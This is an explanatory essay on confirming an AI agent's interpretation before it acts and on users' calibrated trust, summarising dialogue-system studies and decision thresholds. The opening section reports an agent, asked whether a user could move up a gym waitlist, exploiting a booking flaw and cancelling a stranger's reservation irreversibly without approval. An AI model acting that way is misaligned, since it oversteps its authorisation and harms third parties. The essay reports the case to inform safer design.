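# Confirming intent before an AI agent acts, and whether users' trust matches what it understood

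## What a confirmation checks and what calibrated trust means

Intent confirmation means showing a user how a computer system has interpreted a request, and letting the user accept or correct that interpretation, before the system acts. Designers of telephone timetable services worked on the problem in the 1990s because their speech recognisers sometimes got station names wrong. LLM agents have made it more pressing. A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns to write text from very large amounts of it. In an LLM agent, the model chooses and carries out actions on a user's behalf through software tools, which may include web access, email and credit cards, as in NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*.

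An agent's wrong action can do much more harm than a chatbot's wrong answer, which the user can usually fix by asking another question. The risk is greatest with consequential actions, which are those that cost money, reach other people, or destroy or expose something. The worst of these are actions that nobody can undo.

In a case from Australia in August 2026, a man whom the broadcaster ABC called Andrew was using OpenClaw, a popular software agent, to book his gym classes. The agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes weeks or months (accounts differ) beyond the gym's limit. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to the ABC passage quoted in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), the agent replied that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It said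 it had tried this on the person in first place, the cancellation had gone through, and Andrew was now third. He told it to put the person back, which it could not do, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*.

The story rests largely on Andrew's own account, and many readers doubted him because he works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading laboratories usually refuse to do such things. But the case is useful even if some details are wrong, because it separates several things that a single "yes" normally covers.

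### What a "yes" can settle

If the agent had stopped to ask, Andrew's "yes" could have meant that it had heard the request correctly (the right class, week and waitlist), that it had understood his goal of getting a place in the class, or that it could cancel a stranger's reservation to get him one. The last of these is authorization, the user's permission for a particular action, which an agent can lack even when it understands the request perfectly.

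The usual account of the case is that only authorization was missing. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, took this view in its notice, which described the removal as an action that achieved the task in a way the user had not explicitly approved and that the agent could not reverse (ASD, 2026). Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) finds the same pattern across dozens of breaches by AI agents, in which people set the objective and the agents improvised the means.

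The agent may have misunderstood Andrew by taking a question for an instruction, which makes the usual account a little too simple. In the ABC's wording, he asked if it was *possible* to move him up. People often phrase requests that way, but it can also be a literal question (with the answer "yes, by cancelling someone else's place"), and the agent called what it did a test. Asking "Do you want me to move you up the waitlist?" would have cleared up that doubt. But Andrew would probably have said yes, and the stranger would still have lost the place, because the question doesn't mention how the agent would do it.

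The agent seems to have misread Andrew's intent, since he surely wanted a place within the rules and it broke them. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, took roughly this view when she told Information Age that the agent had interpreted the goal literally. This explanation is less helpful as a guide to design. An agent that understands its user's wishes perfectly may still need permission before it spends the user's money, and Andrew's wishes could not give him a right to somebody else's reservation.

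He also could not have closed the gap in advance. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) points out, with some sarcasm, that nobody thinks to ask for a gym class "without hacking anything". For the Indian Express, the open question was how much of the process a user hands over along with the task. If users cannot list every forbidden method beforehand, they have to answer part of that question after the agent has chosen a method but before it uses it.

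### Grounding

The theory behind confirmation comes from the study of ordinary conversation. In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) argued that uttering the right sentence is not enough to add something to a conversation. In their example, Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may not hear her, or he may hear "She's sleeping", think she means Diane, or suppose that Connie is leaving her husband. In each case, Ann and Bob continue with different beliefs about what they have established, and those beliefs can diverge further.

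People prevent this through grounding, in which two people in a conversation establish that the listener has understood the speaker well enough for their purpose. Clark and Schaefer divide it into a presentation phase, in which one person says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) stresses that a contribution is complete only when both have happened. It gives the example of a man who says to a woman, "Do you and your husband have a car?" She replies, "have a car?" He hasn't yet succeeded in asking his question, because she hasn't shown that she understood it.

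Clark and Schaefer rank the evidence a listener can give, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. continued attention;
2. starting on the relevant next turn, such as an answer;
3. an acknowledgement ("uh huh", "I see");
4. a demonstration of what the listener took the speaker to mean, such as a paraphrase;
5. a word-for-word display of what the speaker said.

One of their recorded conversations has almost the same structure as a confirmation dialog. One person reads out a book number, "F six two". The other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the second thanks them and moves on.

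The ranking matters for agents. An agent that says "OK, on it" claims to understand but gives no evidence that it does. Repeating the user's words shows that it heard them correctly and little else. *Miscommunication and error handling*, a thesis chapter on spoken dialogue systems, reports that the dialogue researcher David Traum thought a paraphrase might be stronger evidence than repetition because it shows an interpretation. An agent that starts on the job without replying gives the second kind of evidence, the relevant next turn. This works well between people. In one of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, a man asked who "evaluates" a property and was told the building society's surveyor. The answer showed him at once that his partner had taken the word differently, and he explained in a sentence that he had meant the person who sets the asking price. An agent's next turn may be to cancel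 a reservation, in which case the user learns of the misreading only when the damage is done.

How much evidence of understanding people need depends on what they are doing. Clark and Schaefer set the standard at understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time, since one wrong digit makes the number useless. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of a man arranging to meet someone. If he really hates being stood up in public, he will want strong evidence that the other person has understood. *Miscommunication and error handling* breaks the standard into three parts that a designer can estimate: how uncertain the listener is, how serious a misunderstanding would be, and how much effort it takes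 to give the evidence and deal with the reaction to it. A travel agent repeats "to Paris" because a ticket to the wrong city is a serious error, but the caller has no need to repeat the travel agent's name.

A standing objection to the theory is that if every contribution needs positive evidence of understanding, the exchange never ends, because that evidence is itself a contribution. Clark and Schaefer answer that each piece of evidence needs only weaker evidence in return, until simply carrying on is enough. According to the thesis chapter, it is unclear when and why the requirement lapses. The chapter also points out that lecturers and people sending email assume that all is well until something indicates otherwise. It proposes requiring positive evidence when the stakes are high and accepting the absence of complaint when they are low. This matters for agents because it determines when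 a system may take a user's silence as agreement.

The theory also accounts only for hearing an utterance and grasping its goal, not for giving permission. Its vocabulary tends to obscure this limit because "acceptance" can sound like agreement. In Clark and Schaefer, it means accepting an utterance *as understood*, so someone who hears an invitation, understands it and declines has still grounded it. An agent's approval prompt, the message in which it pauses and asks the user to allow a pending action, commonly uses a single click to establish both understanding and permission.

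### Confirming, asking and telling

Confirmation has two basic forms, explicit and implicit. Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues illustrate both in *Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction* by imagining a caller who tells a telephone train timetable service, "I want to go to Swalmen", a place in the Netherlands. If the service replies, "Do you want to go to Swalmen?", it is using explicit confirmation, a turn whose only purpose is to have the user accept or reject the system's interpretation. If it replies, "When do you want to travel to Swalmen?", it is using implicit confirmation, in which the system shows its interpretation while moving the task on and takes the lack of an objection as acceptance.

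Explicit confirmation adds turns, which users may find annoying. Implicit confirmation is quick when the system has the right station. When it has the wrong one, the caller has to correct the station assumed in the question about time instead of answering it. This takes more effort and, Krahmer and colleagues note, confuses people. How often callers then let the error pass is an empirical question.

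Both forms presuppose that the system has a reading to show. When it has none, or several it cannot choose between, it needs to ask a clarifying question, an open question about what the user means ("Which station do you want to go to?"). *Miscommunication and error handling* explains that a listener who has failed to reach any interpretation, or lacks the confidence to pick one, notices the problem at once, while a listener with a wrong interpretation may find out much later or never. An agent that is confidently wrong therefore has no reason to ask a clarifying question, and the user can catch the error only by seeing the agent's reading.

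A system can also act first and then disclose, which means telling the user what it assumed or did while the action can still be undone. Andrew's agent was frank about what it had done to the person in first place, but by then it could not restore the reservation, so its message was a report rather than a disclosure.

### Trust in a system and reliance on one reading

All of these forms depend on what the user does with the reading on the screen, and trust influences that. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard account, covers automation in general. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, meaning a person or a machine, will help achieve an individual's goals in a situation marked by uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, and the two don't always occur together. For instance, operators may trust a system but have no time to switch it on.

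Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Their examples of overtrust include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also describe two other properties of well-matched trust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, and specificity is how far that trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole.

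Specificity is the property that matters for confirmations. A user asked "Do you want to go to Swalmen?" needs to know whether the recogniser is right this time, not how good it is on average. Unlike a ship's crew, the user has the evidence to judge this, because they made the request. For an agent that confirms before it acts, trust calibration is therefore best defined as the match between how much a user relies on the agent and how much reliance is warranted for each interpretation or action.

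The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful proposals that the user stops when the agent asks for confirmation. The false rejection rate is the share of correct proposals that the user refuses. Suppose an agent shows users its readings of 100 requests, and 90 of the readings are right and 10 are wrong. User A approves all 100. User B stops 8 of the 10 wrong readings and 3 of the 90 right ones. User C refuses 11 at random without reading the prompts, so the figures for C are averages.

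| User | Approvals | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Wrong readings that go through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0/10 = 0% | 0/90 = 0% | 10 |
| B | 89 | 8/10 = 80% | 3/90 = 3.3% | 2 |
| C | 89 | 1.1/10 = 11% | 9.9/90 = 11% | 8.9 |

If asked how often the agent reads a request correctly, A and B may well both say "about 90% of the time", and both would be right. They get the same general trust score, and each has well-calibrated trust in the system as a whole, but A lets through five times as many errors as B. Counting approvals doesn't solve the problem, because B and C both approve 89 readings, very close to the agent's true accuracy, yet C's refusals have nothing to do with which readings are wrong. A's policy may be sensible if errors do little harm and checking is tedious, but it is hard to defend if the ten errors are cancelled flights. Finer statistical measures of calibration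 exist, but the two rates above are enough to distinguish the three users.

Real data suggest that general and specific trust can differ in practice. In research on trust between people, Lee and See find no reliable relationship between the two. They also cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected more of its failures than low scorers, 53.4% against 18.7%. This is a single result, from the condition in which the automation's reliability stayed constant, and the scale measures a disposition rather than an opinion of the particular system. I would not conclude that trusting people make better checkers, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a trust questionnaire can predict who will catch an error.

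For simplicity, the worked example scores only readings, although the catch rate is defined to cover harmful proposals as well as wrong ones. If Andrew's agent had asked first, its reading of his goal would probably have been among the 90 correct ones, and a user who checked only the reading would have approved it.

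## What experiments with spoken dialogue systems found about explicit and implicit confirmation

Most of the evidence on how people respond when a system tells them what it understood comes from telephone services of the 1990s and 2000s. Their speech recognisers made so many mistakes that a few dozen callers could produce hundreds of wrong confirmations. Some studies measured how callers object to a wrong confirmation, while others measured how often they object, which form of confirmation they prefer, or what they remember afterwards, so the results don't form a single comparison of explicit and implicit confirmation. Only counts of how often callers object show what share of wrong confirmations they catch. None of the studies was designed to measure trust.

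### How callers object to a wrong reading

*Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) gives the fullest account of what callers do when a service gets something wrong. Twenty people telephoned two Dutch train timetable services and looked up three journeys on each, for a total of 120 calls. One service used only explicit confirmation and the other used mainly implicit confirmation. The services also had different voices and asked questions of different lengths, so some of the differences found between explicit and implicit confirmation may be due to other differences between the services.

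In one call, the caller wanted to travel from Eindhoven to Reuver. The service asked on what day they wanted to travel to Winsum. The caller ignored the question and repeated the journey, adding that it was for 8 o'clock. The service then asked on what day they wanted to go to Utrecht at 8 in the morning. After another correction, it asked for the departure station, in a question that still presupposed Utrecht and the morning. To answer properly, the caller would have had to name a station and also reject both the destination and the time. Krahmer and colleagues describe this as denying a presupposition, which speakers are known to find difficult.

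Eventually the service asked explicitly whether the caller wanted to go from Eindhoven to Zutphen that day at 20.00. By then only the destination was wrong. The explicit question made it easy to object, and the caller said no and gave the right destination. But the service treated "no" as a rejection of everything, so it discarded the values it had got right and started again from the beginning.

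The replies to right and wrong readings differed as follows.

| Reply | Explicit, right (211 cases) | Explicit, wrong (116) | Implicit, right (87) | Implicit, wrong (29) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of words | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Contains "yes" or similar | 92.8% | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Contains "no" or similar | 0% | 56.6% | 0% | 15.4% |
| Corrects something | 0% | 72.6% | 0% | 92.3% |
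| Repeats something | 8.5% | 23.9% | 2.4% | 61% |
| Has an unusual word order | 3.3% | 4.4% | 1.2% | 26.9% |
| Silence | 0% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 10.3% |

Even when the service asked callers a yes/no question to confirm something it had misunderstood, they said "no" only 57% of the time. Many just gave the correct value. A few said "yes" to accept the part that was right, as in "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel".

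Callers gave longer and odder replies to wrong implicit confirmations, and sometimes said nothing. One caller asked to travel on the first day of Christmas, and the service asked what time they wanted to travel on July 12. When the caller said nothing, the service apologised for not understanding and asked about July 12 again. Silence can mean confusion as well as consent, although callers were silent after only three of the 29 wrong implicit confirmations in the data (10%).

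Both services set the travel date to the day of the call unless the caller said otherwise, so some of the errors came from this default rather than from speech recognition. Krahmer and colleagues found no significant difference between callers' reactions to a wrong default and their reactions to a misheard word.

They also asked how well a system could spot its own errors from users' replies. After an explicit question, the best single sign of an error was a reply without a "yes". Users gave such a reply after 94% of the wrong readings, and 88% of these replies followed a wrong reading. A system that waited for a "no" would have missed 43% of the errors. After an implicit question, the best sign was a correction, which followed 92% of the wrong readings and none of the right ones. The "none" is close to true by definition, since nobody can correct a value that is already right. In an earlier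 paper on the same calls, Krahmer and colleagues tried a combined rule that treated a reading as wrong if the reply had more than eight words, an unusual word order or a correction. This rule found 95% of the errors after explicit questions and 92% after implicit ones, and about nine in ten of the readings it flagged were wrong. A program that learned from all the features classified 96.9% of the exchanges correctly, compared with 68.2% for always guessing that nothing was wrong.

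The program used features that the researchers had labelled by hand, and they present its 96.9% accuracy as an upper limit for a working system. The more important limitation is that they counted an exchange as error-free when a caller explicitly accepted a wrong reading, so the figure measures how accurately the program spotted callers' objections.

The same problem affects the table. Before compiling it, Krahmer and colleagues excluded 44 of the 487 exchanges because the caller had been interrupted, had asked about something else, or had accepted a wrong result, by accident or on purpose. That was sensible for studying how people signal a problem, but it removes the accepted errors, which are needed to calculate a catch rate. If all 44 were accepted errors that followed implicit confirmations, callers accepted 44 of 73 wrong readings in that form, or 60%. If none were, they accepted none.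 The table therefore can't show which form makes people catch more errors.

### How often callers object at all

RoomLine is a telephone system for booking conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. Its developers had 46 first-time users attempt up to ten tasks each, then checked by hand which of the system's interpretations were wrong and whether the caller tried to correct them. No such count is available for the Dutch calls.

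| | Explicit confirmation | Implicit confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Right readings shown | 1,159 | 554 |
| Wrong readings shown | 279 | 229 |
| Wrong readings corrected at once | 250 (90%) | 111 (48%) |
| Share of unopposed readings that were wrong | 29/1,188 = 2.4% | 118/672 = 17.6% |

When RoomLine explicitly asked callers to confirm what it had understood, they corrected nine in ten of its misunderstandings. In most of the other cases, callers ignored the question and tried to change the subject. When RoomLine confirmed implicitly, by including what it had understood in its next question, callers left half of the misunderstandings uncorrected, at least at first.

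The last row is calculated from the developers' counts and assumes that callers never "corrected" a right value. A lack of objection to an implicit confirmation is only weak evidence that the system understood correctly. Of all the readings that RoomLine confirmed implicitly, 71% were right, compared with 82% of those that callers didn't immediately object to. RoomLine raised its confidence to 95% when callers didn't object, the same score it gave when a caller said "yes" to an explicit question. That score was too low for a spoken "yes", since over 99% of the readings that got one were right.

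Callers often seem to have stayed silent deliberately. Of the 118 errors they let pass after an implicit confirmation, they corrected 49 later in the call, and 47 of those would have spoiled the booking. They mostly ignored harmless errors. For instance, if RoomLine wrongly noted a request for a whiteboard, this didn't matter to a caller who just needed a room on Friday morning. Callers never corrected 14 of the errors that mattered. They therefore eventually corrected at least 77% of such errors (47 of 61, leaving out any they corrected immediately).

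That is fairly reassuring for a booking system, where a correction two turns later is as good as an immediate one. It is much less so for an agent that acts as soon as a turn passes without an objection, because the relevant catch rate is then the 48%.

RoomLine's choice between the forms depended mostly on the system's confidence in its interpretation rather than on chance, and it never used implicit confirmation for simple commands such as "help", so part of the gap may come from what was being confirmed. A gap in the same direction appeared among callers to a group of American travel-booking systems, who took longer to recover from an error, and failed more often, when they discovered it through implicit rather than explicit confirmation.

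An experiment can avoid the problem of selection by planting the errors, as Zou (2020) did in a master's thesis at Gothenburg, *An Experimental Evaluation of Grounding Strategies for Conversational Agents*. The service asked 22 callers simple questions about the current date and time and, by design, got one answer wrong in each of two short dialogues. For example, if a caller said it was the 26th, the service continued as if they had said the 1st. In one dialogue, it repeated the wrong value on its own before the next question ("OK, 1st. What time is it?"). In the other, it included the value in the question ("What time is it on 1st?").

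Zou calls the "OK" version explicit, but it doesn't ask the caller to accept or reject anything, so both versions are implicit confirmations by the definitions used here. The difference between them was still noticeable. Going by the replies that Zou prints in an appendix, 16 of the 22 callers reacted to the wrong value when it stood alone and 11 when it was embedded. Five callers reacted only to the standalone value, none reacted only to the embedded one, and six reacted to neither. If the wording made no difference, a five-to-nil split in either direction would occur about one time in sixteen, so the evidence is only suggestive. Leaving out replies that were only a hesitation or a "What?", the counts are 14 for the standalone value and 10 for the embedded one.

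Zou ran significance tests only on the callers' ratings. The standalone version scored slightly higher for naturalness (3.59 against 3.27 out of 5) and ease (4.27 against 4.09), but neither difference was significant. Still, 15 of the 22 callers said they preferred it.

Callers might object more often in real use, because those in the experiment had nothing to lose from a wrong date and the service could not accept corrections. They might also object less often, because callers in the experiment had to rate how easy it was to "find out the wrong feedback" after the first dialogue, which must have made them more alert to errors in the second. Some callers who answered the question without objecting may have noticed the error, so the counts show how many people reacted and can only suggest how many noticed.

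### When the system shows its interpretation

In these studies, callers were mostly checking whether the system had heard their words correctly. But a system can get every word right and still misunderstand the request. Tsourakis, Lisowska and colleagues (2010), in *Examining the Effects of Rephrasing User Input*, give the example "When is the meeting next Friday?", which could mean the coming Friday or the one in the following week. A word-for-word transcript would look correct under either interpretation.

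Researchers tested 14 people on a handheld tablet, seven with a calendar application and seven with a medical translator. Participants spoke a request, looked at what the system displayed, and pressed "Yes" or "No", so confirmation was always explicit. The displayed text varied. One version showed the raw transcript, and the other showed a rephrasing that the system generated from its own interpretation. For example, "Is there a meeting on Friday morning?" was rephrased as a question about meetings between 06:00 and 12:00 on Friday 19 March 2010.

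Of all the studies here, this one comes closest to measuring calibration, because it counted mistakes in both directions. In the two versions of the calendar, participants accepted a wrong output in 1.7% and 3.0% of all exchanges and rejected a correct one in 6.3% and 8.2%. The recogniser made at least one error in 40% to 50% of the calendar sentences. If half of the outputs were wrong, which is only a rough guess, participants caught about 94% to 97% of the wrong ones and rejected about 13% to 16% of the correct ones. The catch rate is high, but participants' only task was to check the outputs. They had no booking to finish and never saw an answer to their request, so they had no outcome to hurry towards.

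The false rejections are harder to explain. Tsourakis and colleagues did not know whether the cause was carelessness, the small screen or the way the output was written. Still, the rejections suggest that asking for confirmation can have a downside even when the system is right.

In about 12% of interactions, the rephrased version hid an important recognition error. This seems to have been mostly helpful. If the recogniser garbles a word but the system still arrives at the right meaning, a user who sees the transcript will reject a request that would have worked. Calendar users needed 2.5 attempts per task with rephrasing and 3 with the transcript. The benefit depends on the rephrasing accurately describing what the system is about to do. It did in this calendar, because a fixed grammar produced the text directly from the system's internal representation of the request.

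Users took longer to check a rephrasing, 5.8 seconds against 4.3 in the first calendar session. They can also read one without checking it. Two of the four calendar examples in the paper match a date to the wrong weekday. One gives 17 April 2010 as a Wednesday when it was a Saturday, and the other gives a Sunday as 15 March, which was a Monday. Exact dates give users something definite to compare with what they meant, but they also look authoritative.

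In the questionnaires, calendar users said they were more comfortable with the transcript but thought misunderstandings were easier to clear up with the rephrasing. Each application had seven users, and neither difference was statistically significant.

### What users prefer, and what they remember

Research has paid more attention to which kind of confirmation users prefer than to which helps them detect errors, and the two can differ. *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts, 2006) analysed 152 calls by 39 students to TOOT, an experimental train information service, and compared three of its several versions in detail.

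| Average per task | Explicit confirmation, system leads | Implicit confirmation, shared lead | No confirmation, caller leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 13.4 | 11.7 | 16.2 |
| Misrecognised turns | 2.8 | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| Corrections by the caller | 1.3 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| Corrections that TOOT misrecognised | 0.3 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Satisfaction (out of 40) | 31.25 | 24 | 22.1 |

Callers liked the explicit version best even though the implicit one took fewer turns. On a scale of 1 to 5 for whether they would use such a system again, they gave the explicit version 3.5, the implicit one 2.6 and the one without confirmation 1.7.

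These differences can't all be credited to explicit confirmation, because the versions also differed in who led the conversation. When TOOT asked a specific question, it only had to recognise a short list of city names or days, which is far easier than recognising whatever a caller chooses to say. An explicit version also gets many "yes" and "no" replies, which are easy to recognise and lower the number of errors per turn. The satisfaction scores may mostly reflect how often the recogniser failed.

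Callers' corrections are more informative about the form of confirmation itself. TOOT misrecognised about a quarter of the corrections in the explicit version and 70% in the implicit one. Its designers had written grammars for the answers they expected but none for corrections, so it was likely to misrecognise a caller who answered a question about the time by correcting the city. Failed corrections also led to more failures, because people correcting a machine tend to speak more loudly and slowly, which recognisers of the time handled badly. The error rate rose from 43% on the first attempt at a correction to 63% on the third. In the implicit version, 42% of corrections were attempts to restart the whole task, compared with none in the explicit version.

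Litman and colleagues also noticed that the system's wording strongly affected what callers did next. When TOOT rejected an utterance and asked the caller to repeat it, 59% of the corrections were straight repetitions, compared with about a third after a misrecognition, when TOOT didn't ask for a repeat.

*A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling* (Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg, 2004) added a third option, a single confirmation of everything at the end. Users of the speech system preferred this final confirmation when nothing had gone wrong and explicit confirmation when something had. This suggests that asking people which form they prefer partly measures how many errors they happened to meet. A designer who surveys users of a reliable system will learn that they want fewer questions, but will learn little about the occasional bad error. Researchers still usually ask about preference.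 The most recent of these comparisons, *User preference in conditional and unconditional grounding in turn-based spoken dialogue systems* (de Waard, 2022), tested whether 20 people preferred a prototype that asked for explicit confirmation depending on its confidence or one that always repeated the user's answer in the next question.

Users' memory of a dialogue matters when they could still catch an error later, as RoomLine's callers did. In *Explicit feedback from users attenuates memory biases in human-system dialogue* (Knutsen, Le Bigot and Ros, 2017), participants and a simulated dialogue system took turns mentioning landmarks from a list. After each mention, the other either repeated the landmark word for word or accepted it implicitly by carrying on. In a later test, participants recognised the landmarks they had mentioned better than those the system had mentioned, but word-for-word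 repetition narrowed the gap.

People therefore seem likely to remember what they asked for better than what the system proposed. An assumption that an agent makes on its own ("I'll use your work address") would be among the first things they forget. As the paper's title indicates, the feedback that helped came from the users, so the user should repeat the value. In a confirmation, the system normally repeats it and the user only has to say "yes". The experiment also tested memory for things said correctly, so it doesn't show that repetition helps anyone notice a mistake.

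### What carries over to LLM agents

These experiments all used systems far less capable than an LLM agent, and the newest dates from 2022, so applying their results to agents requires inference. The findings about users' behavior are the safest to carry over, because they don't depend on how the system arrived at its interpretation. Users object more often when a system asks them outright than when it mentions its interpretation in passing. They put their effort into correcting errors that threaten their own goal, and they often object without saying "no". The Dutch finding about default assumptions is especially useful, because an agent that fills in a missing date or recipient makes the same kind of assumption as a timetable service that defaults to travel today.

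RoomLine also confirmed many values by accident. For example, it might tell a caller how many rooms were free on Monday afternoon between two and four, and then ask what size they wanted. It mentioned the day and times only because the sentence needed them. Callers often failed to correct errors in these prompts too. Agents write sentences like this all the time, and an agent that takes the user's next message as approval of everything in the last one assumes the user checked it all, which many users won't have done. A "no" is also ambiguous, because 19% of RoomLine's callers said "no" even when the values mentioned in passing were right, presumably in answer to the question itself.

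Correcting an implicit confirmation should be easier with an LLM agent. Much of the trouble in the TOOT and Reuver calls came after the caller had noticed the error, because the recogniser could not handle an unexpected correction. A language model can usually interpret "no, Reuver" wherever it turns up in the conversation. That removes much of the old case against implicit confirmation, but it doesn't help users who never notice the error. Some of the callers who let errors pass in Zou's experiment and in RoomLine may not have noticed them, though the counts can't show how many.

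The error rates don't apply directly to AI agents. In RoomLine, between a fifth and a third of the confirmed readings were wrong, so callers had good reason to listen closely. People who see one wrong reading in a hundred may well check less carefully, so the 90% catch rate for explicit confirmation may overestimate how many errors users of a reliable agent would catch.

The errors were also easier to recognise than an agent's. Reuver and Winsum are different places, and the caller knew which one they wanted before phoning. A request to an agent may have a dozen parts, some of which the user has not thought about, and a wrong reading can still produce a sensible plan, which an LLM will describe fluently, that isn't what the user wanted. Unlike the grammar in the calendar experiment, an LLM can also describe one action and then take another, so a user can check the description carefully and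 still approve the wrong thing.

Finally, every proposal in these experiments was harmless, so callers only had to judge whether the system had understood them, not whether it should be allowed to act. The catch rates therefore measure only how often callers caught misunderstandings. They do not show how many of RoomLine's callers would have stopped the system from cancelling someone else's booking to get them a room.

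## Choosing between acting, implicit confirmation and explicit confirmation

Once an agent has interpreted a request, it can act without comment, show its interpretation while it carries on (implicit confirmation), or stop and ask (explicit confirmation). Spoken dialogue systems had to make this choice after almost everything a caller said, and many based it on the confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, that the speech recogniser gave each guess. *Miscommunication and error handling* describes a typical scheme with four bands: the system silently accepts a guess with a high score, confirms a fairly high one implicitly and a fairly low one explicitly, and rejects anything lower.

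The order of the bands makes sense, but the rule doesn't specify where to put the boundaries. Designers mostly chose them by intuition and kept them fixed for the whole call, so a score of 0.7 led to the same response for a destination as for a minor detail. A designer can instead pick the cut-off that produces the fewest mistakes in recorded calls, but this treats accepting a wrong guess and rejecting a right one as equally bad. The thesis chapter *Making grounding decisions* reports that when Bohus and Rudnicky estimated the harm from each kind of mistake using one system's calls, wrong acceptances did more harm. They later let the cut-off vary with the state of the conversation, and in many states the best cut-off was zero, which means accepting every guess.

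Confidence scores also can't be read as probabilities. In calls to HIGGINS, a Swedish research system, guesses with higher scores were right more often, but a score of 0.6 didn't mean a 60% chance of being right. Most scores fell near the middle of the scale, where they were of little use to the system.

### Horvitz's thresholds

Eric Horvitz proposed deriving the thresholds from the benefits and drawbacks of each option in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that worked alongside the Outlook email software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something because of it. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment filled in.

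Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes: the system acts or doesn't, and the user wants the action or doesn't. Let B be how much better off the user is if the system performs a wanted action than if it does nothing, and H how much worse off they are if it performs an unwanted one. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected gain from acting is pB − (1−p)H. This is zero at

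p* = H / (B + H),

and the system should act only when p is above p*. If an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the threshold is 50%. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%.

Asking is a third option. It is usually a little worse than doing what the user wants, because they have to answer a question, but much better than doing something they don't want. This creates two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting. Suppose B is 1, H is 9, a question about a wanted action is worth 0.8, and a question about an unwanted one is worth -0.2. The system should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the action is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and about 98%, and act if it is higher. Without the option to ask, the threshold for acting would be 90%.

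The thresholds also depend on the situation. An unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting. It does less harm on a large screen, where it covers less. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold falls. LookOut let users enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly.

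When LookOut acted wrongly, the worst result was usually an unwanted calendar window, and the user still had to save the appointment. Its question, whether the user wanted help with scheduling, was also easy to answer. Horvitz's model therefore gives asking one fixed value when the user wants the action and another when they don't. It doesn't separate out cases where the user says "yes" to something they don't want. When an agent is about to send money, those mistaken approvals account for most of the remaining risk.

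### Adding the errors that users miss

Skantze (2007), in a paper also called *Making grounding decisions*, took a step towards including users' mistakes. He used HIGGINS, a system that guided pedestrians through a virtual city and located them from descriptions such as "I can see a red building". He used 2,007 utterances from sixteen people to estimate how many syllables each system response added to the dialogue, counting both the system's speech and the user's. Of the efficiency measures he tried, the total number of syllables best predicted user satisfaction.

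Silently accepting a wrong guess leads to a misunderstanding that adds syllables later. Rejecting a right guess adds the syllables needed to get the same information again. Implicit confirmation adds a few syllables each time, plus all the syllables the misunderstanding causes whenever the user fails to correct a wrong guess. Explicit confirmation also adds a few syllables, plus those needed to get the information again whenever the user fails to confirm a right guess.

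Users failed to correct 82% of the wrong guesses that HIGGINS displayed, and they failed to confirm 33% of the right guesses it asked about. Skantze thinks this was partly because the system used very short phrases ("Red?") with unsophisticated intonation, so users often didn't realise what the phrases were for. In three of his examples, the best response calculated from his formulas and estimates depends heavily on what is at stake.

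| What the system thinks the user said | Syllables lost to a misunderstanding | Reject | Confirm explicitly | Confirm implicitly | Accept silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They can see a two-storey building | 11 | below 71% | never | never | above 71% |
| They can see a mailbox | 76 | below 11% | 11–76% | 76–83% | above 83% |
| They want to go to a cash machine | 262 | below 47% | 47–96% | never | above 96% |

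Knowing that a building has two storeys rules out few locations, so that detail isn't worth asking about at any level of confidence. A wrong destination sends the user across the city, so the system should ask about it unless it is almost certain. Implicit confirmation is the best choice only in a narrow range of confidence, because a display that users ignore four times out of five does little to prevent misunderstandings.

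The model still omits an important error, which is that users may say "yes" to a wrong guess. Skantze assumes they never do, and so counts only the syllables of the exchange when the system asks explicitly about a wrong guess. That assumption was roughly true of people who had just spoken a single word and heard it repeated, but it is much less safe for someone looking at an agent's plan to reorganise a shared folder.

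### A cost comparison for agents

A simple comparison can include this error by giving each form of confirmation a catch rate. The formulas and numbers below are an illustration and do not come from a published model. They use the following quantities, with costs in minutes of the user's time:

- p, the probability that the agent's reading is right;
- L, the loss if a wrong action stands;
- c, the cost of showing the user a confirmation, which is lower for the implicit form;
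- d, the catch rate, which is also lower for the implicit form;
- u, the cost of putting things right if the agent has already acted and the user then objects.

If the agent acts silently, the expected cost is the probability of a wrong reading times the loss:

(1−p)L

If it acts and shows its reading as it carries on, the user either misses the error and suffers the loss, or catches it and pays to put it right:

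c + (1−p)[(1−d)L + du]

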